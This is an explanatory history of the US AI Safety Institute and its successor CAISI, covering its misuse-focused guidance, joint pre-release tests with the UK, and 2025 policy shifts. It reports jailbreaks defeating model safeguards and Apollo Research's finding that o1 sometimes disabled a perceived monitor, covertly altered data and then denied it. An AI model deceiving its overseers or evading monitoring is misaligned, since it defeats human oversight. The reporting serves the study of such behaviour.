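# Alignment research at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, CAISI

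## The institute's founding plan and what it said about alignment, 2023–2024

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was the original name of a small federal body that tests advanced AI models and writes voluntary guidance for their developers. The Department of Commerce announced it in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the country's measurement agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

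Alignment research is the part of AI safety that addresses the danger that a capable model might pursue aims nobody intended. The institute's first head of AI safety came from this field, yet most of the institute's published work concerns other topics, mainly what a malicious person could do with a model and how well a model withstands attack. The change of government in January 2025 does not fully explain this focus, because the institute's main draft guideline for developers already covered only misuse in July 2024.

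### A safety institute inside a measurement agency

NIST, which dates from 1901, describes itself as a "non-regulatory federal agency" within the Department of Commerce. Its mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. Most of what it does is remote from politics. The services that the agency lists alongside its AI page, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), include calibrating instruments, supplying reference materials against which laboratories check their own measurements, distributing the time, and keeping a public database of software vulnerabilities. (The page went online in 2017; its present title follows President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

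As a non-regulatory agency, NIST does not regulate industries or make its standards compulsory, as the engineers' association IEEE explains in *NIST*. It can publish a good method for testing a model, but it cannot order a company to hand the model over or stop a release if the results are alarming. Any test of a company's unreleased model therefore depends on the company's consent, which is why the agreements the institute reached with developers in 2024 mattered so much to it.

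The institute grew out of Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities in Historic Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce described its share of the work as a mixture of standards, evaluation, reporting requirements and voluntary measures. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines to help developers carry out red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.

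The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" also bears directly on alignment. It covers large, general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such a model might, for example, make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A person could exploit that last ability, but a model with unintended aims would also need it, so the order behind the institute's founding left room for work on alignment.

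On 1 November, two days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) reported the announcement of the US institute that same day. Britain founded its own AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at the summit, and the two institutes planned from the start to work together.

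The founding announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), gave the institute practical tasks: to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide testing environments in which researchers could evaluate "emerging AI risks". Alignment would fit under emerging risks, but so would many other topics. Where the announcement uses the verb "align", it refers to coordinating work with allied countries' institutes.

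In February 2024, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, formerly an economic policy adviser to Biden, as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced. The same month, the government set up a consortium around the institute with more than 200 member organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft. By the first anniversary of the executive order, the department put the membership at about 280. Such a consortium gives a standards agency access to outside expertise, and it suits NIST's usual practice of developing voluntary standards with industry.

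The British institute shared the initials AISI with the US institute and still uses them, though the S now stands for Security, and Canada has an institute that also goes by CAISI. The US institute's newest name was in use by 12 October 2026, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, an Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), described the change from CAISI as recent. The US institute has remained a single organization under NIST through its name changes.

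### What counts as alignment work

"AI safety" covers so many concerns that a safety institute could work for years without studying alignment.

Alignment research is the study of whether a model pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, and how to detect or prevent that. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings to make it helpful, and the chatbot learns to flatter people because flattery earns good ratings. Detecting the flattery, or finding a way to train it out, is alignment research. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses a model as a tool. If a terrorist asks a model for help making a nerve agent and gets it, the model has done what its user wanted, and the harm comes from the user's aim.

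Tests of models differ in a similar way. A capability test measures what a model can do. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for instance, evaluators ask a model to break into a remote server and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and success is evidence of hacking skill. A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections hold up. A red team might repeatedly reword a forbidden request to see if the model eventually complies. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do. An evaluator might set a programming task that has no solution, then watch whether the model reports failure or rigs the checks so that its program appears to pass.

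Capability and propensity tests need nearly opposite conditions. In a capability test, evaluators want the model's best performance, because a model that fails through lack of effort looks safer than it is. They therefore adjust the prompts, add software tools and sometimes retrain the model. In a propensity test, pushing the model in this way can spoil the result. If an evaluator tells a model to win at any cost and it cheats, the evaluator supplied at least part of the motive. Propensity tests therefore need their own set-ups, not just a few questions added to a large programme of capability tests, and usually someone has to read through what the model did as well as check the final score.

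Capability results matter for alignment because a model with bad aims is a serious danger, rather than a nuisance, if it can also evade oversight. But a capability score alone doesn't measure a model's aims.

Three labels are enough to sort the institute's work:

- Direct alignment research sets out to learn whether models pursue unintended aims, or how to detect or prevent it. A propensity test designed for that purpose counts, as does a method for catching deceptive behaviour.
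- Indirect alignment evidence is a finding about unintended model behaviour that comes out of work done for another purpose. If a team measuring programming skill discovers that a model has tampered with the scoring, the discovery belongs here even though nobody went looking for it.
- Neither covers the rest, including a test of whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, and a test of whether its refusals survive clever rewording.

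The label depends on the question the researchers asked and what they found, not on the job title of the person in charge or whether the word "safety" is on the cover. The label "neither" does not reflect a work's value. A good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may well prevent more harm than a mediocre alignment paper.

### The strategic vision and the head of AI safety

In May 2024 the institute published a strategic vision, its first general account of its aims. The U.S. Department of Commerce presented it as a plan to "advance the science of AI safety and facilitate safe and responsible AI innovation". The institute reasoned that beneficial AI depends on safety and safety depends on science, but that frontier models had no standard metrics and methods of testing them were immature. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practice,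 and support the institutions and networks working on the subject. It planned to test advanced models, write guidelines on evaluations and reducing risk, and conduct and coordinate technical research. Raimondo emphasized a scientific network with allied countries and argued that "safety fosters innovation".

Technical research was the part of this plan with the most room for alignment. A measurement agency could clearly help there, since alignment researchers lack agreed ways to measure deception or unintended aims, just as evaluators lack agreed ways to measure dangerous skills. But "the science of AI safety" covers both kinds of work, so the institute could have fully kept its promise just by building better tests for weapons knowledge.

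Paul Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety in April 2024 gave stronger grounds for expecting alignment work. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* announced the appointment. Few people have a longer record in alignment. Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and did pioneering work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it towards the kind they prefer. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on keeping future systems in line with human interests, and launched an effort to have outsiders evaluate frontier models, which is now part of the evaluation group METR.

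The job description in the same announcement is much narrower than this biography would suggest. Christiano was to design and run tests of frontier models, with a focus on "capabilities of national security concern", and to contribute guidance on such evaluations and on ways of reducing risk. In the terms set out above, the focus is on capability tests, rather than the government research into whether models can be trusted that his biography would have led one to expect. The guidance on reducing risk might have extended to alignment methods, but the announcement mentions alignment only in its account of Christiano's earlier career, not among his duties.

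Christiano had also worked on outside evaluation of frontier models, and someone who cares about alignment has good reasons to want a government that can test models competently, whatever it tests for first. Skills, staff and access built for one purpose might later serve another. Still, his appointment is better evidence of whom the institute wanted than of what it planned to study. Its first large piece of guidance, published three months later, kept to the job description.

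### NIST AI 800-1

That guidance was the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which NIST numbered AI 800-1. The institute released it as a draft for public comment on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the executive order. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), it was one of five products the Commerce Department announced to meet the order's timetable. Its advice is voluntary and is meant mainly for the companies that first develop a model.

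The guideline covers misuse, as its title indicates. Its introduction describes the risk that models "will be deliberately misused to cause harm", and the glossary defines misuse risk in almost the same words. The examples are weapons development, cyberattacks, help with deception and obfuscation, and sexual images of children or of real adults who did not consent. The institute referred readers to other documents, including NIST's general framework for managing AI risk, for bias, discrimination and invented facts. The most important sentence for alignment is in an endnote, which states that the document "does not cover risks from accidental AI harms to public safety". Writers on AI risk commonly distinguish misuse, where somebody intends the harm, from accidents, where nobody does. Harm from a model that acts on aims its makers never intended counts as an accident, so the guideline does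 not cover it.

The procedure recommended in the draft also supports this conclusion about the institute's priorities, which an endnote alone might not establish. A developer starts by drawing up "threat profiles", which must each specify a threat actor, the harmful task the actor might accomplish with the model, and the capabilities that would make it possible. The developer then estimates the resulting harm, decides how much risk is acceptable, protects the model against theft, and tests whether it has the relevant capabilities. A red team tries to get past the safeguards. The developer should release the model only if the remaining risk is tolerable, and should then watch for misuse and report what it finds.

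If a model deceives its own developer without any outsider asking it to, there is no malicious actor to enter in the profile. The later steps work from the profiles, so nothing prompts the developer to look for the problem. The capability tests might show that the model can deceive people, but not whether it does so unprompted. The red team would find out how the model behaves under attack, not in ordinary use. A determined developer could enter the model itself as the threat actor, but the draft doesn't suggest this, and its discussion of insider threats is about employees.

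Some of the draft's advice would also help against a misaligned model, such as guarding the model's parameters closely, releasing it in stages, and halting development when the risk cannot be managed. The draft also adopts the executive order's definition of red-teaming, which covers more than misuse because it includes the search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". The narrow scope is unlikely to come from ignorance of the alignment literature, since the draft cites a 2024 survey of unsolved problems in the alignment and safety of language models for the point that a model's performance on one task may be poor evidence of its performance on another.

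At least one group of alignment researchers quickly pointed out the gap. In September, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has worked on alignment since long before current models existed, responded with *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). MIRI welcomed the draft, acknowledged its focus on malicious actors, and noted the need for future guidance on "accident and misalignment risks". It also warned that evaluations can create a false sense of security while understanding of AI systems remains so limited, and asked for concrete "red lines" in development and a way to withdraw unacceptably dangerous models quickly. MIRI seems to have expected guidance on misalignment to follow, which was reasonable in 2024, when the institute was less than a year old.

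The institute revised its misuse guideline after comments from more than 70 experts, and NIST (2025) released the longer second draft on 15 January 2025, with comments open until 15 March. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) adds advice for cloud providers, app stores and others who handle a model after its developer. It recommends that companies assess how much risk a model adds beyond the tools already available to a wrongdoer. New appendices cover chemical and biological misuse and cyber misuse. Some of the language is softer than in the July draft, which had raised the possibility of not developing a dangerous model "at all", while the January draft refers to delaying its development.

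The position on accidents stayed the same, and a footnote repeats the exclusion word for word. A new appendix on measurement discusses fully autonomous systems, a topic that could raise the question of a model's own aims, but the institute notes there that most misuse tasks involve a malicious person using the system "as a tool". The institute comes closest to addressing accidents in the chemical and biological appendix, where it invites organisations to also consider unintentional harm caused by researchers or organisations without enough safety expertise.

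The January revision dropped help with deception and obfuscation from the introduction's list of ways people might misuse a model. That item, included in the July version, had echoed the executive order's third example. The revision mentions the evasion of human control only where it quotes the order's definition of a dual-use model, and the main text bases no practice on it.

The institute's instructions did not require it to focus so narrowly on misuse. The executive order had called for guidelines on "safety, security, and trustworthiness", and an October 2024 presidential memorandum on AI and national security used the same three words when it directed the institute to issue guidance on testing and managing risk. Starting with misuse was defensible, because other parts of government already understand the dangers of weapons and cyberattacks, and an evaluator can compare what a person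 achieves with and without a model. There was no comparably settled way to test for unintended aims. Still, the institute chose this focus twice under the administration that had founded it, the second time five days before Donald Trump returned to office.

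## Joint tests with the UK before release, late 2024

While drafting its misuse guideline, the institute also arranged to test models itself. In 2024 it reached agreements with the British institute and two American companies, and by December it had tested a new model from each company before public release.

### How the institute got access

On 1 April 2024 Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, work together on technical research, and exchange information and perhaps staff. They also planned at least one joint test on a publicly available model. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, Raimondo promised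 faster work "across the full spectrum of risks".

On 29 August, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agreement allowed it to receive major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements also provided for joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

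These terms were broad enough to allow alignment research, since a team with early access to a model can study whether it deceives people as well as whether it can hack. The institute has since renegotiated the agreements, and NIST lists another joint exercise with the UK in 2026.

UK AISI had started testing models before its US counterpart. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that the company had already worked with UK AISI on a test of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model it released in June 2024.

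### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first model that both institutes tested and reported on. Anthropic saw their initial findings before it released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published the results on 19 November. The quotation marks around "joint" in the headline of MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) are partly justified, because each institute ran its own tests, although they helped each other with methods and with interpreting the findings.

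In their technical report on the model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared the model with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task in many steps. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, the model replied with some reasoning and a command, and the software ran the command on an isolated computer and sent back the output. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. Before the main runs, staff tried the setup on practice tasks and fixed problems that might be holding the model back.

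To test hacking ability, US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional competitions. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, which reduced the risk that the model had seen the answers in training. UK AISI's experts graded each challenge by the skill it required, starting at the level of a technically minded non-expert. Testers at UK AISI also gave the model hints on a few challenges it had failed, to find out how much human help it needed. On one of these, the model could not write a working attack even after the testers had supplied the strategy and part of the code.

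The main capability scores are below, along with those for OpenAI's o1, which the institutes tested a few weeks later using nearly the same methods. The best comparison model's score is in brackets. In the hacking tests, a model gets credit for a challenge if any of ten attempts succeeds. The other scores are averages over attempts.

| Test | Run by | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
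| Hacking, Cybench | US AISI | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking, non-expert level | UK AISI | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK AISI | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine learning models | US AISI | 57% (46%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Many of these differences are within the margin of error. Two of the figures, taken here from the detailed results, are also higher in the institutes' summaries. The summaries give 48% instead of 46% for the best rival at improving machine learning models, and 46% instead of 36% for o1 at apprentice level.

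UK AISI chose not to publish its biology results, so only US AISI's are public. US AISI used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks, such as interpreting DNA sequences and finding faults in laboratory procedures. With programming tools, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on DNA and protein sequences, matched them at reading tables, and did worse on the other three question sets. These tests did not cover knowledge of biological weapons, which US AISI left for later work.

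The safeguard tests gave the clearest results. US AISI put harmful requests to the model, first plainly and then with four jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A second language model rated each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help). Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored 1, but with each jailbreak at least half scored 4 or 5. UK AISI reused an attack it had written for the June version. The upgraded model complied with 78% of requests from the same public collection on the first attempt and 98% within five attempts. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other public models. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the findings on biology and safeguards raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety".

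The institutes wrote that nobody should take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release, because they had tested a narrow range of abilities in a limited time. They expected users to find better ways to draw out the model's abilities and get around its safeguards. They had also spent much less on each task than a human worker would cost, so the scores might understate what the model could do with a larger budget. They had tuned their agent software mainly to the two Claude models, which may have put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage.

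### From task to score

For its test of AI development, US AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which an agent has to improve a machine learning system. In one task, the agent trains a program to identify sea creatures in underwater photographs. In another, it makes a language model run faster without changing the output.

The agent receives instructions, usually some working code to start from, and the measure by which the testers will judge the result. It can write and run programs and install software from the internet. It has up to 60 messages to work with and cannot submit a solution until it has used a third of them. The testers then measure the solution's performance on data that they have held back. Because one task might measure accuracy and another speed, they convert each result to a common scale:

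score = (agent's result − baseline) ÷ (best human result − baseline)

The baseline is the performance of the starting code or a very simple method, and the best human result usually comes from a public leaderboard. Suppose the starting code identifies 50% of the photographs correctly and the best human entry identifies 90%. An agent that reaches 80% has gained 30 of the 40 points between them, so it scores 75%. The testers count anything below the baseline as 0%, anything above the best human result as 100%, and a missing submission as 0%. They average the scores from five attempts at each task, then average the results across the nine tasks.

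The upgraded Sonnet's averages ranged from 10% for speeding up the language model to 80% for a forecasting task about Parkinson's disease. Overall it scored 57%, compared with 46% for the June version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

So the model could close more than half the gap between a simple starting point and the best human work on small, self-contained problems. This result depends on the test set-up. In December the institutes tested both versions of Sonnet again as comparison models for o1, allowing ten attempts per task and more messages. The upgraded version now scored 49%, and the June version fell from 46% to 30%, although neither model had changed.

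The formula also doesn't account for how the agent got its result, so an agent that exploited a flaw in the scoring would get the same credit as one that did honest engineering. Telling the two apart requires reading the record of what the agent did. Staff at both institutes read some of these records, but mostly to find bugs and judge skill. UK AISI noted, for example, that Sonnet tended to try a plausible solution immediately when it could have collected data first. The American institute did not publish a study of cheating until December 2025.

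### The test of o1

OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their test results on 18 December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but this time did not test its safeguards. They gave no reason, but their copy of o1 lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public version, so a safeguard test would have been hard to interpret. They compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

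The institutes divided the work as before, and UK AISI again kept its biology results private. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The security experts read transcripts of the models' attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the models could and couldn't do.

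Overall, o1 performed about as well as the other models. The exception was Cybench, where it solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. In biology, US AISI rewrote some of the multiple-choice questions so that the models had to produce their own answers. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the models had been getting some questions right by ruling out the wrong options.

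The main limitation was the version of o1 that the institutes received. It had trouble using tools and formatting its output, and the institutes had to adapt their agent software to help it recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about any other version of o1, including the one OpenAI released.

### Deception, scheming and sabotage

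Neither joint report contains a test of whether a model deceives its users, schemes against its developers or sabotages its work. The closest test is a group of 28 tasks called "Avoid Shutdown", which UK AISI included in its tests of o1. The agent must set up a program that writes a certain value to a file after the agent has stopped running, while an adversary may try to stop the program. o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts and the upgraded Sonnet in 21%.

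A model that wanted to resist its operators would need skills of this kind. But in this test the model avoids shutdown because the task requires it, and UK AISI counted the results under software engineering. The institutes' hacking score would also be a poor measure of this threat. Given ten attempts at each task, o1 succeeded at least once on 57% of them. That is the relevant figure for a hacker who can keep trying until something works, but a model trying to escape notice may not get ten attempts, because its operators might see the first failure.

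Apollo Research, an outside evaluation organisation that specialises in deceptive AI, did test o1 for scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of a model's developers or users. Apollo published its results in the same month, and OpenAI (2024) summarised them in the model's system card, the company's public account of its safety testing. Apollo's researchers gave o1 a goal and a task, then let it discover while working that the developer or user wanted something else. The model could adopt the intended goal, openly pursue its original goal, or secretly pursue it while pretending to cooperate.

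o1 sometimes chose to pretend. In some runs it tried to disable what it took to be a monitoring system, and in others it quietly altered data to favour its own goal. When the researchers questioned it afterwards, it nearly always denied what it had done or made up an explanation.

In most of these runs, Apollo told the model to pursue its goal strongly, which supplied part of the motive. The results are therefore better evidence that o1 could scheme than that it was inclined to. Apollo also ran versions in which it gave the model a goal without telling it to pursue the goal strongly. Scheming was rarer in those runs but still occurred, and they come closest to testing whether o1 was inclined to scheme. All the scenarios were artificial, and Apollo chose them to make scheming the best strategy.

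Apollo thought catastrophic harm from such behaviour unlikely because o1 did not seem capable enough as an agent, though Apollo's tests were not designed to assess that. The joint tests provide some evidence of o1's limits as an agent. For example, it succeeded in only 2% of its attempts at long machine learning tasks in UK AISI's tests. The joint reports describe these limits but do not mention that o1 sometimes deceived the people it worked for.

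Crude methods for such tests were available in 2024. Apollo ran its tests without access to o1's full reasoning. OpenAI had used another model to search about 100,000 of o1-preview's responses, and the reasoning behind them, for signs of deception, and this monitor flagged 0.17% of them. The immaturity of these methods is at most part of the reason the institutes did not run such tests. A measurement agency might reasonably have waited for better-established methods, but the institutes published findings on hacking and biology that they themselves called preliminary.

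### Whether these tests count as alignment work

Someone who wanted to credit the joint reports with alignment research would point to two of the domains, AI development and safeguards.

The argument for testing models on AI development is that a model able to do AI research could speed up progress beyond what people can supervise, or help build successors that share its faults. A government that wants to act before then needs to know how close models are to that ability. The institutes made part of this argument, writing that the rapid pace of AI development was a central difficulty for the science of AI safety. UK AISI also lists "autonomous capabilities" separately from misuse among the risks it tests for.

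However, the specific danger the institutes described was that someone could misuse a general model to build a specialised one for cyberattacks. MLAgentBench also gives a loyal model and a disloyal one the same score if they do the engineering equally well. By the labels in the previous section, these tests are neither direct alignment research nor indirect evidence.

It is harder to say whether the safeguard tests count as alignment research. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests using some of the same techniques that they use to make models honest and helpful. If a change of wording defeats the training, the model has learned something shallower than its developer intended, and its honesty may be just as shallow. UK AISI's tests of agents also include something like a propensity measurement. Without a jailbreak, the upgraded Sonnet complied with about 13% of a set of harmful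 tasks, and a simple jailbreak template raised this to 84%.

Still, in each of these tests the harmful aim belongs to the person making the request. A model could refuse them all but deceive its developer about something else, or give in to every jailbreak without having any aims of its own. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* presents the safeguard tests as a way to help developers protect their systems from deliberate misuse. Because the tests addressed misuse, this work also falls under "neither", although an alignment researcher could learn more from it than from the hacking scores.

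### The San Francisco meeting

The day after the Sonnet results came out, the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The network had ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was its first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the network's priorities as the risks of synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound), the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. In a fact sheet on the launch, NIST announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content.

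The network also presented its first joint test. In October and November the American, British and Singaporean institutes had each run Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta had made public, on three existing benchmarks. These covered school mathematics, answering questions about a text, and general knowledge in fourteen languages, so the test had no bearing on alignment. The teams knew that current models already scored near the top on at least the first two benchmarks. Singapore AISI explained that the purpose was to learn how to run a test together rather than to produce new results. That is a sensible first step, because small differences in set-up can change a score, as the two Sonnet results on MLAgentBench show.

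On the first day of the meeting, NIST also announced that the American institute had formed a taskforce with other federal agencies, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. This announcement is a better guide to where the institute was heading. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, reported that the taskforce would coordinate research and testing in areas such as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Governments worry about what an enemy might do with a model in all these areas, and the institute had organised its testing around them two months before the Trump administration took office.

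## From safety institute to standards centre, January to July 2025

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 along with many other Biden-era measures. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that the repeal was no surprise, and that attention would turn to what the new administration did with the projects the order had started. The institute, one of those projects, lost the instructions behind much of its work. But the Fortune journalist David Meyer pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) that the repeal did not abolish it.

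Trump signed a replacement order on 23 January, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The president's advisers on science, AI and national security had to review everything agencies had done under the old order, and the agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan. The order does not mention the institute, but the misuse guideline, which the institute had written to meet the old order, fell within the review.

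### Departures, Paris and the staff cuts

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February. Insurance Journal (2025) quoted her farewell post, in which she called the institute's future "bright", but also reported that nobody outside the administration knew its plans for the institute. NIST had no permanent head either, because its director had left at the start of the year to run a private standards body.

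Two days later, Reuters published *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), citing three people with knowledge of the plans who said the institute's technical staff would not be going. The summit, on 10 and 11 February, was a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting where the United States had announced the institute. Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation, which included two officials from the White House science office. The administration cancelled the trips of Commerce and Homeland Security officials. In Paris, Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", a remark that Axios (2025) linked to the threat the institute then faced at home. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI. Less than three months earlier, it had hosted its allies' safety institutes in San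 Francisco and become chair of their network.

At home, the institute's staff were at risk of losing their jobs. On the first day of the administration, the government's personnel office had sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider dismissing employees on probation. New federal employees are typically on probation for a year, regardless of performance, and are much easier to fire during that time. The institute was so new that nearly everyone there was on probation. On 19 February, Axios's *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) described the institute as "gutted" and reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 of its roughly 3,400 employees. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff who ran the subsidies for semiconductor factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022.

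The institute's defenders that week talked mostly about security and business. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that the whole industry depended on the institute for basic coordination. These were sensible arguments to make to a government that cared about China and industry, and they described the institute's record accurately. It had published little alignment research that its defenders could have cited.

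The cuts on 3 March were far smaller than staff had feared. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of whom had jobs connected with the CHIPS Act, according to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025). None of the 73 was technical staff. The next day, Axios (2025) reported that the institute had "so far been spared" because of pushback from Congress, support from the technology industry, and the technical expertise of its staff. The personnel office had meanwhile added a paragraph to its memo clarifying that it was not ordering any dismissals. *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, described the threat to the institute as "existential" but said it had not come to pass.

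Axios also reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had an unannounced testing agreement with the institute, signed under Biden. Musk was then running the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, so some former officials took the agreement as a good sign for the institute. The staff had evidently kept testing models during the weeks in which they expected to lose their jobs. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it said that both the American and British institutes had tested the model beforehand.

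In March, Wired reported that NIST was sending members of the institute's consortium new agreements that no longer listed "AI safety" among the skills it wanted them to contribute. NIST instead asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", a phrase that also appears in Trump's January order. The new list did not by itself stop any research, but an alignment researcher reading it would reasonably have concluded that NIST wanted other kinds of work.

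The wording has since shifted further in the same direction. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, posted in July 2026, NIST allows members to describe the consortium publicly only with a set statement. The consortium's stated purpose is to promote "innovative and secure" development and use of AI, whereas in 2023 NIST wrote of "trustworthy" AI.

### Lutnick's statement of 3 June

Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had given some hints of his views before he took office. At his confirmation hearing in January he praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and held up its voluntary cybersecurity standards as a "light-touch model" that the rest of the world might follow. On 3 June he announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes CAISI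 as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI, and gives it six groups of tasks:

- Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. These tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
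- Assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people are adopting foreign systems, and how the international competition stands.
- Look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior".
- Develop test methods and run tests with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
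- Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

The first, second and fifth of these describe work the institute was already doing, such as its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and the TRAINS taskforce. The work on adversaries' systems was new, and much of what the institute published would soon be about models from two Chinese developers. Opposing foreign regulation was also new, and was closer to trade diplomacy than to measurement.

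The statement uses "safety" only as part of the institute's old name and does not use "trustworthy" at all. In 2024, NIST had described the institute's purpose as being to "advance the science of AI safety" and address the risks of advanced systems. The statement has no equivalent of the first aim. It also omits the authentication of AI-generated content, which had been one of the founding tasks, and does not mention universities, civil society or the allied institutes. Nor does it mention "alignment", which had never been on the institute's list of duties.

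The most significant change for alignment may be the shift from "emerging" to "demonstrable" risks. The 2023 announcement had promised testing environments for "emerging AI risks", which can include risks whose existence researchers still dispute. A demonstrable risk is one that somebody can show. Hacking skill is easy to demonstrate, because the model being tested either retrieves the hidden text or doesn't. The danger that a future model might hide its aims from its developers is much harder to show in advance.

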